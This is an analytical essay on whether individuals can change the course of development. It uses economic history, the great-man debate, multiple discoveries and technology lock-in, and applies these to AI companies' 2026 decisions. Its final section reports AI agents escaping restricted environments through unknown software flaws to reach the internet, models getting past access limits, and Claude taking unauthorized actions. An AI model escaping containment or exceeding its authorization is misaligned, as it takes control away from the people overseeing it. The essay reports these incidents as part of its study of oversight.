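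British manufacturers could draw on private wealth and their own profits. Germany had less private capital available for industry, so large banks raised the money and often helped to run the firms. In Russia even the banks were too weak, so the state used taxes and foreign loans to build railways and support heavy industry. Latecomers also tended to grow in more sudden spurts and to build larger factories.

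This theory still has a pattern, because the substitutes depend on how far behind a country is when it starts. It also keeps part of the order. Somebody has to supply capital before heavy industry can grow, but it doesn't have to be a class of wealthy merchants. A stage model is safer if it specifies what has to happen before the next stage and leaves open who or what will make it happen.

France posed a different problem for Rostow, who placed its take-off in the decades before 1860. Lévy-Leboyer and Lescure write in *France* that Gerschenkron considered most of that period, up to 1848, one of relative stagnation. He saw a spurt in the 1850s, followed by fairly slow growth until shortly before the First World War. If he was right, France had a burst of growth without the steady progress that was supposed to follow a take-off.

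### The missing entrepreneurs

Someone could accept all of Rostow's averages and still object that they explain very little. A national investment rate only summarizes individual decisions, such as one merchant risking his savings on a mill, another buying land, and a minister borrowing money for a railway. People in the same conditions could have decided differently. On this view, entrepreneurs, rulers and inventors determine whether a transition happens, where it starts and what form it takes, and historians divide it into stages afterwards.

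The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a version of this argument in *The Creative Response in Economic History* (1947). He wrote that in a capitalist society, opportunities and conditions "act through entrepreneurial activity". When conditions change, most businesses expand or cut back what they already do, but some do something new, which Schumpeter called a creative response. He thought historians could explain a creative response afterwards, but hardly anyone could have predicted it from the conditions alone.

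Russia is a good test case because so much depended on the government. Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903, expanded the railways and attracted foreign capital, and industry grew by about 8 percent a year during the 1890s. If the state was making up for missing preconditions, the timing may have depended on whether the tsar appointed a minister like Witte. But Witte's predecessors had also built railways and sought foreign loans, so another minister might have done much the same thing.

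Rostow thought that take-off depended partly on people's decisions. He described "strategic choices", such as whether a newly independent country would spend its energy on war or on modernising its economy. He also thought that take-off usually had to wait until a group committed to modernisation came to power. But the choices he describes are made by whole societies, and he says little about which person could have changed them.

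In *French Entrepreneurship and Industrial Growth in the Nineteenth Century* (1949), the historian David Landes pointed out that studying only successful economies, such as those of America and Germany, could not show how much businessmen mattered. So he studied France, which had fallen behind, and he thought the character and mentality of its businessmen explained a good deal of its slow progress. The typical French firm belonged to a family that valued security and social standing above growth and disliked borrowing from outsiders. French society also had little respect for business.

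Gerschenkron replied in *Social Attitudes, Entrepreneurship and Economic Development*, an article from the early 1950s, by comparing France with countries that had similar attitudes. Russians were at least as hostile to entrepreneurs, yet Russian industry had grown very quickly. Germany also had many family firms and an aristocracy that looked down on trade. And France had produced some very bold businessmen, including the Pereire brothers, who founded the investment bank Crédit Mobilier in 1852 and financed railways across Europe. Gerschenkron accepted that hostile attitudes could delay industrialisation but doubted that they were a major obstacle.

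Gerschenkron's argument was stronger, because an attitude common in both fast-growing and slow-growing countries cannot by itself explain why one of them lagged. In 1978 the economic historians Patrick O'Brien and Caglar Keyder argued that French income per person had grown about as fast as British income over the nineteenth century. If they were right, part of the French lag that Landes and Gerschenkron were trying to explain did not happen.

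The dispute is also a poor test of individual initiative. A mentality shared by thousands of manufacturers is a social condition. If almost all of them would have made the same cautious choice, replacing any one of them would have changed nothing. A better test would be someone who broke with usual practice and did something nobody else was about to do. Such cases are hard to identify. Thomas Cochran, a historian of American business, noted that an entrepreneur's role depends on a mixture of personality, culture, technical knowledge and physical resources, which makes one person's contribution difficult to separate from the rest.

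### Great men and the societies that made them

Victorian writers had already argued about individual influence in more extreme terms. In *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), the essayist Thomas Carlyle claimed that the history of human achievement was at bottom the history of great men. He expected critics to reply that the times produce the man, and answered that many ages had needed a great man and collapsed because none came. He compared ordinary times to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that ignites it.

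Carlyle compares the hero to a spark that lights dry fuel. The comparison partly undermines his argument, because any spark would light the fuel. He can be right only if nobody else would have taken the hero's place and the result depended on the hero's own qualities.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that great men, unless their origin is supernatural, are products of their society, just as its language, knowledge and institutions are. He concluded that the real explanation of any change they bring about must lie in the conditions that produced them.

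But this does not show that individuals make no difference. A great man can have causes and still be irreplaceable. Spencer would also need to show that if the great man had died young, the same society would have produced someone else who did roughly the same thing.

The psychologist and philosopher William James attacked this gap in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880). He asked whether social pressures had converged on Stratford-upon-Avon in April 1564 so strongly that, if Shakespeare had died as a baby, another mother there would have had to produce a duplicate. James compared Spencer's method to blaming a dinner for thirteen people when one of the guests slips on an icy doorstep months later and dies. The dinner was part of the history that led to the fall, but someone trying to prevent another fall would put ashes on the step.

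James's own theory borrowed from Darwin. Tall trees help long-necked giraffes to survive, but they do not cause a giraffe to be born with a long neck. In the same way, society adopts some geniuses and rejects others, but it does not produce them on demand. Those it adopts change it, and each change closes off some later possibilities, which makes history path dependent. James accepted that conditions set limits, since James Watt could not have built a steam engine in a tribe that had never learned to smelt iron.

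James is right only if exceptional talent arises largely by chance and society can develop in more than one direction. But chance helps his case less in a large population. Suppose one person in ten million has the talent for a certain invention. A town of 10,000 might wait many centuries for such a person, whereas a country of 50 million would have about five at any time. Although each would have the talent by chance, the country could count on having a few such people. This reasoning doesn't apply to kings or ministers, because a country has only one of each at a time, however many people could have done the job.

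James was also careless with his examples. He explained the long stagnation of Sardinia and Corsica by saying that nobody born there had enough ability and patriotism to inspire a national movement. His only evidence for the lack of leaders was the lack of progress. But Corsica had produced Pasquale Paoli, who led an independent republic from 1755 until France conquered it with a much larger army in 1769.

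James's account of prediction is more useful. Physicists predict only that water will boil if someone lights a fire under it. Similarly, James thought a historian could have predicted that Germany and Italy would unite if somebody managed to start the process. But nobody could have predicted that each would unite under one dominant state instead of forming a federation, because this depended on Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III holding power at the same time. A forecaster might therefore predict an outcome correctly but be wrong about how it comes about.

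The philosopher Sidney Hook made the argument more precise in *The Hero in History* (1943). He called a person eventful if their action changed the course of history, even if almost anyone in the same position could have done it. His example was the Dutch boy who saves his town in the story by putting a finger in a leaking dike. He called a person event-making if they changed the course of history through exceptional intelligence, will or character. Such a person may also help to create the opportunity. Hook's main example was Lenin, without whom he thought the Bolsheviks would not have taken power in 1917.

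Eventful and event-making people both need a point at which history could have gone more than one way. An eventful person only needs to be in the right place at that moment. To show that someone was event-making, a historian must also show that a typical replacement would have acted differently or failed. Critics of stage models don't need to show this, because an unremarkable official who happens to control a vital decision can upset a forecast as badly as a genius can.

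### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to show that nobody could predict the course of history, whether or not great men direct it. His target was historicism, which he defined as the belief that social scientists should discover the laws of historical development and use them to foresee the future. The preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) sets out the argument in five steps:

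1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that there can be no scientific theory of historical development from which to predict history.
5. Historicism therefore has an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

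This is a strong argument against predicting the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out predicting how fast they will come. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price found that the scientific literature had doubled roughly every 10 to 15 years for much of the previous three centuries. Someone who extended that trend in 1900 could have estimated the number of papers in 1950 without any idea of quantum mechanics. A forecaster who doesn't know how a discovery will work can also give a probability instead of a firm prediction, for example a 30 percent chance that it will arrive within ten years.

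Popper wrote that his argument did not rule out every social prediction, and that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. But he warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions that sustained it change. Price's trend could not continue indefinitely, because there would eventually have been more scientists than people.

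The content of a discovery can also change the rate of later discoveries. The printing press made it much easier for scholars to build on one another's work, and someone who extended an older trend in the spread of knowledge would have missed the change. Rates are therefore easiest to predict while the way people do research stays much the same. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI takeoff, because they cover a period when it is expected to change. Popper's argument is a good reason to trust such forecasts less the further they extend beyond that change, though it does not make them impossible.

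### Berlin on inevitability

Isaiah Berlin's objection was partly moral. In his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, he criticised historians who explain events by vast impersonal forces and treat people as instruments of those forces. He argued that it would make no sense to praise or blame anyone if nobody could ever have acted differently. Yet historians who claim to be determinists still call ministers reckless and generals incompetent. Berlin thought that nobody had shown determinism to be true, though he did not claim to have disproved it. He also thought that people who really accepted it would have to change almost everything they say about one another.

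Berlin's argument doesn't refute a stage model, because a belief can be uncomfortable and still be true. A stage model doesn't have to deny free will either, since a popular concert may be certain to sell out even though every fan is free to stay home. The argument is more effective against people who use a forecast as an excuse. If the forecaster assumed nobody would stop a development, someone with the power to stop it cannot cite the forecast as proof that they had no choice.

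The historian E. H. Carr argued in *What Is History?* (1961) that historians should explain what happened, not speculate about what might have happened. He suspected that people mostly imagine alternatives to events they dislike. That is a fair warning against wishful thinking, but historians cannot avoid alternatives altogether, because saying that the railways caused a boom implies something about what would have happened without them.

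### Ideal types and large numbers

A defender of stage models can say that the critics expect too much of them. In a 1904 essay, the sociologist Max Weber described the ideal type, a deliberately simplified pattern, such as a perfectly competitive market, that researchers compare with real cases. No real market matches it exactly, and researchers use the differences to identify what they need to explain. Gerschenkron used Britain in much this way. By comparing Russia with the British pattern, he saw that the Russian state was doing what private investors had done in Britain.

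Rostow himself called his stages an arbitrary and limited way of looking at history. If they are only an ideal type, a country that skips one does not prove him wrong. But a pattern that no case can contradict cannot be used to predict what will happen next. Weber warned that scholars who construct an ideal sequence of development can easily mistake it for a force that drives real events. Rostow's statement that investment doubles within two or three decades was a factual claim, however, and Britain was evidence against it.

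The other main defence is that individual differences cancel out in large numbers. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle gave an example in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857). Every year, about the same proportion of people forgot to address the letters they posted, so the post office could predict roughly how many such letters it would have to deal with, even though nobody could predict who would forget.

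Statistics explains why this works. If *n* people decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of saying yes, the share who say yes typically differs from *p* by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If 10,000 manufacturers each have a 50 percent chance of investing in new machinery, the share who invest will usually be within about half a percentage point of 50 percent. With only four manufacturers, the typical difference is 25 percentage points, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that none invests. The same theory of human behaviour therefore gives a reliable forecast for 10,000 manufacturers and a very poor one for four.

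The number of people can also be misleading if some have much more influence than others. If one company makes half of all investment and fifty others make 1 percent each, the total is about as unpredictable as if there were four equal companies. Large numbers also don't make the total more predictable if everyone copies the same leader, because they all repeat the leader's mistakes.

Sometimes a single actor is enough to start the next stage. Suppose each country that could build a new weapon has a 20 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 20 countries, the chance that at least one builds it is almost 99 percent. With four, it is 59 percent, and persuading one of them not to build it lowers the chance to 49 percent. The outcome claim is much easier to defend when many actors could take the next step than when only a few could.

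The averaging defence therefore works fairly well for investment by thousands of merchants, but badly for a reform that depends on one finance minister or a takeoff led by a handful of AI companies. The companies' decisions might still be predictable if they all face the same pressure from rivals and investors. This is Spencer's argument again, and it requires evidence that the pressure is strong enough to make anyone in their position choose the same way.

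## Would someone else have done it anyway?

Spencer thought society would have supplied a substitute for almost any great man, and James thought it often would not. Neither had much evidence, but later researchers have collected some. This evidence is easier to interpret if we separate a person's effects on whether something happens, when it happens, what form it takes and who controls it.

Alexander Graham Bell made little difference to whether or when the telephone arrived, but a great deal of difference to who controlled it. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Bell and for Elisha Gray each filed papers at the United States patent office describing a telephone. If Bell had never lived, Americans would almost certainly have had telephones within a few years, and probably fairly similar ones. But Bell got the patent, and his company had a legal monopoly on American telephones until the 1890s.

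### Discoveries that several people made

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. The writer Kevin Kelly quotes two of their examples on his blog, The Technium: astronomers in Italy, Germany, Holland and England all discovered sunspots in 1611, and four scientists formulated the law of conservation of energy in 1847.

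The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 such "multiples" by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. He argued that multiples were the normal case and that single discoveries needed explaining. According to John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton reasoned that most single discoveries would have been multiples if the first person to publish had not forestalled the rest. Merton's evidence was that scientists worry so much about priority, which would make little sense if they had no rivals. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem.

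Derek de Solla Price, who measured the growth of the scientific literature, offered a simple model of how researchers miss some discoveries and duplicate others. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get exactly one, and 264 get two or more. Merton's counts of double, triple and quadruple discoveries fit this pattern quite well.

If each discovery attracts μ successful attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a particular discoverer has no rival is

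P(no rival) = e^(−μ)

When μ is 1, as in Price's model, 37 percent of discoverers have no substitute. When μ is 3, the share falls to 5 percent. The evidence people use to show that discoveries are inevitable therefore also fits a world in which researchers miss many discoveries they could have made.

A substitute also tends to come sooner when more teams are working on the problem. Suppose each of ten teams would succeed once in ten years on average, and success is equally likely at any time. If the winning team had not existed, one of the other nine would have succeeded about 1.1 years later on average. With only two teams, the average delay would be ten years. Historians can rarely measure this delay directly, because the other teams usually stop once somebody announces the result.

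Lists of multiples are seriously limited as evidence because they leave out everything that only one person found and cannot include what nobody found. The article that (Roughly) Daily quotes similarly says that so many examples show that multiples are not very rare, but not how common they are. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and found the inventors more or less interchangeable. That finding is less impressive than it sounds, because Ogburn and Thomas included only inventions that more than one person had made.

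We also learn little from the lists about inventions that came late. Gregor Mendel published the laws of inheritance in 1866, and almost nobody noticed until three botanists reported the same laws in 1900. Someone compiling a list could count this as another multiple, but biologists had gone 34 years without the idea. Shops sold few wheeled suitcases before the 1970s, although a Victorian workshop could have made one.

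The more broadly an invention is described, the more inevitable it looks. Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Edison's electric light that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. The list is good evidence that someone else would have made an electric light, but much weaker evidence that someone else would soon have made a cheap, long-lasting one with a power network to run it. Kelly believes that technology has a largely inevitable direction, but he admits that a convincing proof would require running history more than once.

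### Why technologies come in a certain order

Multiples suggest that inventors are working at a common frontier, and the economist Robert Heilbroner thought this frontier could move in only one direction. In *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967), he argued that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill, hydroelectric power had to follow steam, and nuclear power had to follow electricity. He was writing about societies that wanted to develop such technologies, and accepted that many did not.

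Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, technology usually advances in small steps, and its general direction seems predictable. The last is weak. He wrote that many scientists would be willing to predict technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, but their willingness does not show that they would be right.

His explanation is more persuasive than his evidence. An inventor can use only what people already know, so nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Society also has to be able to build the invention. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in ancient times, but it was a toy. Watt and his partner Boulton needed large iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century they had trouble getting the pistons to fit. A useful engine also requires other industries to supply parts and adapt their products, and that takes specialised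 firms and a lot of capital.

This argument fits the world as a whole better than it fits any one country. A country can import technology it never learned to make. Many African countries, for example, built mobile phone networks without first connecting most homes to landlines. Gerschenkron's latecomers skipped steps in the same way. But the first country to develop a technology still needs the prerequisites, however brilliant its inventors are.

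Heilbroner also allowed more room for choice than his opening claim suggests. Inventors in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the method did not take root there. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds. So the order of inventions could be fixed even if governments and buyers decided where each one spread. In a footnote, he quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying and at least 20 methods of birth control. He used these clusters as evidence that inventions do not arrive at random, but they also show that people can often meet the same need in many ways.

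### What happens when a leader dies

Inventors usually have rivals, but a country has only one head of government at a time. Simply comparing growth under different leaders won't show how much leaders matter, because growth affects who is in power. Voters tend to re-elect governments in a boom, and coups are more common when the economy is doing badly.

Jones and Olken (2005) solved this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and kept 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they had enough data. They excluded assassinations, since a crisis might provoke one. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has nothing to do with the economy, so the change of leader works like a natural experiment.

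For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally did. If leaders made no difference, the ratio *J* of the actual variance to the normal variance would be about 1. It was 1.31. The effect of leaders, θ, is then

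θ = σ · √((J − 1)/T)

where σ is the normal yearly variation in growth, about 6 percentage points in these countries, and *T* is the five years in each period. This gives a θ of about 1.5 points. A leader who is one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six, therefore raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy is about 16 percent larger than it would have been under an average leader.

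The formula assumes that a new leader resembles the old one no more than anyone else would. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, as seems likely, the true effect is larger. Growth was about as likely to rise as to fall after a leader's death, so the changes were not simply the result of disorder after the death. Jones and Olken also repeated the test with the dates of death moved back five or six years and found no unusual changes, as expected if the method works.

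Jones and Olken found that a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year in autocracies, but they found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest in those with no political parties or no legislature. A legislature can block an unusual policy, and a party may choose a successor who thinks much like the last leader, but the study cannot separate these two explanations.

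The poorest countries also showed no effect on average. Jones and Olken suggest that weak or failed states may be unable to carry out what their leaders want. If so, a leader needs an effective organisation as well as freedom from other people's control to make a difference. Witte's Russia was an autocracy with a working bureaucracy, so by this standard we might expect one appointment to matter there.

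The study is the best evidence that some powerful people are hard to replace, because the leaders died by chance and the results could be compared with normal variation. But it covers only 57 deaths, so it could have missed a small effect in democracies. It also measures only the speed of growth within a few years. A bad ruler may delay a country's progress by a decade without changing whether it eventually industrialises.

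### How early choices settle which technology wins

In a market, someone who chooses early enough can have a lasting effect without the power of an autocrat. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), using a model of two technologies that improve as more people use them. In the model, two equally common types of buyer arrive in random order and choose whichever technology is better for them at the time.

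Suppose each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth one more point to the next. If n_A people have already bought A and n_B have bought B, the payoffs might be:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Prefers B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first, each buyer chooses their favourite. But once A is three buyers ahead, even someone who prefers B gets more from A. From then on everybody buys A, so B never catches up.

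If the first five buyers prefer A, A, B, A and A, A's lead goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and A has won. If the second buyer prefers B instead and the other four are unchanged, A's lead goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, and the contest is still open, with a two in three chance that A will win. If the first five prefer B, B, A, B and B, then B has won. The technologies and the mix of preferences in the population are the same in all three cases.

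In this example, a buyer's influence depends almost entirely on when they arrive. Before anyone has bought, A and B are equally likely to win. A's chance rises to 67 percent if the first buyer prefers A and falls to 33 percent if the first buyer prefers B. It takes nine buyers on average to settle the outcome, though one time in four the first three are enough, and anyone who buys after that has no influence.

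Someone who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Early choices make no lasting difference, however, if technologies get worse as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams. When this happens, buyers tend to choose whichever technology is behind, and the market settles near an even split.

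The better technology doesn't always win. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each buyer, and technology B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and so every later buyer chooses A too. But if everyone had chosen B, every buyer from the fourth onwards would have been better off.

Arthur's model leaves out companies that own the technologies. A company that understood the model might sell below cost to the first few buyers, and the outcome would then depend more on its managers and less on chance. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that buyers who try to predict what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

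The car may be a real example. Petrol, steam and electric cars competed in the 1890s, and Arthur dates petrol's lead to 1896–1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, which increased its lead. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that steam could have been as good or better with equal development, but he urges caution about such claims.

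### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Remington built about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and schools taught it. Later typewriters did not have this problem, but the layout stayed.

The economic historian Paul David made the story well known in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typists and employers were trapped because typists would learn the layout that most offices had, while offices would buy the machines that most typists could use. He also repeated a claim that the US Navy had tested August Dvorak's later layout and found that typists recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

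The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's test was badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than QWERTY typists given the same extra training. If the two layouts are about equally good, keeping the old one was not a mistake.

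According to a critical survey of path dependence, available on FindLaw, the critics would accept lock-in as economically important only if people are stuck with something worse than a known alternative and the cost of switching is not high. QWERTY probably fails this test. But Liebowitz and Margolis were arguing about whether the market had chosen badly, and a choice between two equally good layouts can still depend on chance. If Sholes had arranged his keys differently, a billion people might now type on another layout, even if none of them typed any faster. So QWERTY supports the claim that early choices can fix the form of a technology, but it gives little reason to think this choice did harm.

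### Competition over long periods

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that technology can seem unstoppable when studied over centuries but full of choices when studied one invention at a time, and that both views can be right at their own scale. People may reject a technology for many reasons, but if it makes the groups that adopt it richer or stronger, those groups gain ground and the others have to adopt it too or lose out. Over long periods and across many competing groups, effective technologies spread whatever any one group decides.

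He gave the same account in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, by then as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He added that individual effort can meet resistance from the system, sometimes about as strong as the effort itself. For example, if a company stops selling a profitable product, its customers go to its rivals, who then have more money to expand.

How long competition takes depends on how much advantage the technology gives. Suppose adopters start with 1 percent of the world's resources, and their resources grow by a factor of 1 + *g* each year relative to everyone else's. They control half after

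t = ln(99) / ln(1 + g)

years. If *g* is 1 percent, this takes about 460 years, which leaves many generations free to decide for themselves. If *g* is 10 percent, it takes about 48 years. If adopters double their relative resources every year, it takes less than seven. A technology as powerful as forecasters of takeoff expect would therefore leave much less time for choice than most earlier technologies did, especially as the calculation ignores groups that copy the leaders.

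Some evidence supports this mechanism. *Rise of the War Machines*, an analysis of military technology over almost 10,000 years before the industrial revolution, finds that world population, connections between regions and enabling inventions such as ironworking all predicted change well, while the size and government of individual states made little difference. Research by the political scientist Helen Milner suggests that international competition makes countries adopt new technology faster. But we can't learn much from a dataset covering ten millennia about whether a ruler could have delayed a weapon by twenty years, which might have been all that mattered to people living at the time.

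Heilbroner had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thought technology most resembled an independent force in modern market economies, where many firms adopted whatever was profitable and governments had little power to control the results. He believed this was true of one period of history, which would last until governments gained much more control over technology than they had in 1967.

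### A weapon that one country gave up

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. His decision ended a large and technically successful programme that had run for more than 25 years. The country soon destroyed its stockpile, and in 1972 governments agreed on a treaty banning such weapons.

Nixon's decision ended the US biological weapons programme and helped to change who led the field, but it did not eliminate the weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

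It is also unclear how much depended on Nixon himself. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, and many of Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Another president might have made the same choice a few years later. Because the United States gave up so little, the case is better evidence about declining a weapon of doubtful value than about declining one that could decide a war. That fits Dafoe's account, in which restraint is easiest when the technology gives its users only a small advantage. A single case can't establish the rule, though, and people notice technologies that a government publicly cancels more readily than those that nobody funded.

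### Which effects one person can have

One person is least likely to change whether a technology ever arrives. The evidence for this is strongest for technologies that many people are trying to build with shared knowledge, and that give their users a large advantage. It is weak for ideas that few people are looking for. Price's model implies that forecasters should estimate how many independent teams could succeed, which they can do without settling whether history in general is inevitable. Teams that rely on the same published idea or supplier should not count as fully independent, because whatever stops one may stop them all.

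A person can affect the date more easily, but can cause a long delay only if there are few capable rivals or the person controls most of them. Jones and Olken's results suggest that the head of a powerful organisation can change its pace by a large amount if nobody can overrule them. But if they slow only their own organisation, competitors may make up much of the difference.

The order of stages is harder to change where one technology depends on another. Heilbroner's steam engine, for example, could not have come before accurate metalworking. Where the order reflects only what was cheaper or more popular, a funding decision could reverse it.

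Individuals have the most influence early on, over what form a technology takes and who controls it. Arthur's model explains why an early choice of form can last, but it applies only when a technology gains from having more users. Control can last without that condition, since a patent or a secret can be enough to keep it. A delay of a few months may also change who gets a technology first, even if it hardly changes when the technology arrives. This matters most when whoever succeeds first can use the technology to extend their lead, as an AI company could if its systems took over its research.

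## Which decisions have changed the course of AI development?

During 2026, the leaders of a few AI companies chose several times to slow part of their companies' work, and the US president chose not to make them slow down. Each company had capable rivals, and AI was already doing a growing share of the research. If a few people can change the course of a takeoff, some of these decisions should have had a noticeable effect on AI development.

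For each decision we can ask who made it, what else they could have done, what changed, for how long, and whether rivals filled the gap. No case has a control, because we can't see how the autumn of 2026 would have gone without the pauses. The best substitute is the company's earlier plan. If a company meant to release a model in October and released it in November, the decision in between probably delayed the release by a few weeks. It is mostly guesswork whether the decision slowed the whole field.

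### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice, in August and in September, after its models got past limits on what they could access. In August it also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

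The September pause was broader and shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During those 11 days, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

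OpenAI could have looked for these flaws while training continued. It stopped training first, which lost it some days of work but also changed how training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it restarted training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

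OpenAI also made some future pauses automatic. According to Fortune (2026), new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Managers no longer have to decide to pause the model in these cases, although they can still change the rule.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, and the hold on the largest run may have caused a longer delay. But staff could presumably do other research in the meantime, so OpenAI's progress may have been delayed by less than the length of the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause, but it must have planned that release well before. Rivals can benefit from an 11-day gap without doing anything differently, so it is almost impossible to detect whether they responded.

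### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described it as a planned October release that people expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company could instead have released it to a few selected customers, as it had done with other models.

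OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The earlier model was due in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. They may have received a better model than the one they missed, but outsiders cannot compare the two, so they can't tell how much of any improvement came from the extra time.

OpenAI remained among the leaders despite the delay. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percent on a test of AI agents, at less than a third of the cost, and also did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement on the company's own scale of danger, one level below Critical. OpenAI was selling it less than two months after shelving another model for safety reasons.

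OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models throughout. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on AI companies' calls for regulation, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two models on 9 November. Customers tired of waiting for OpenAI could use a rival's models instead, but there is no evidence that Google or Anthropic brought a release forward because of OpenAI's decision.

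### Anthropic withdraws a promise

The decisions at OpenAI stopped work that was under way or ready to sell. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders instead changed what the company had promised to do in future. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in the version of 24 February. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

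Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if it stopped while the others carried on, it would fall behind and the world would be no safer. Anthropic was applying to itself the claim that someone else would have done it anyway. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company, but any leading company could make it. If they all do, none of them pauses, and each can cite the others as proof that pausing would have been pointless.

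Many of their employees saw the same problem. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, few of whom had the authority to stop development themselves, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research everywhere at once.

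Nobody has shown that dropping the pledge allowed a training run that the old policy would have stopped. Anthropic also continued to pause some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Fortune reports that this shift began in April. Anthropic's pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

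The clearest effect of the February decision was to let Anthropic's managers decide whether to stop and when they have done enough to start again. Under the old policy, a critic could point to a missing safeguard and say that the company had promised to stop. Some supporters of these policies had also hoped that rivals would copy them and that governments would later make them law. Withdrawing the strictest promise may have made both less likely, but nobody can measure by how much.

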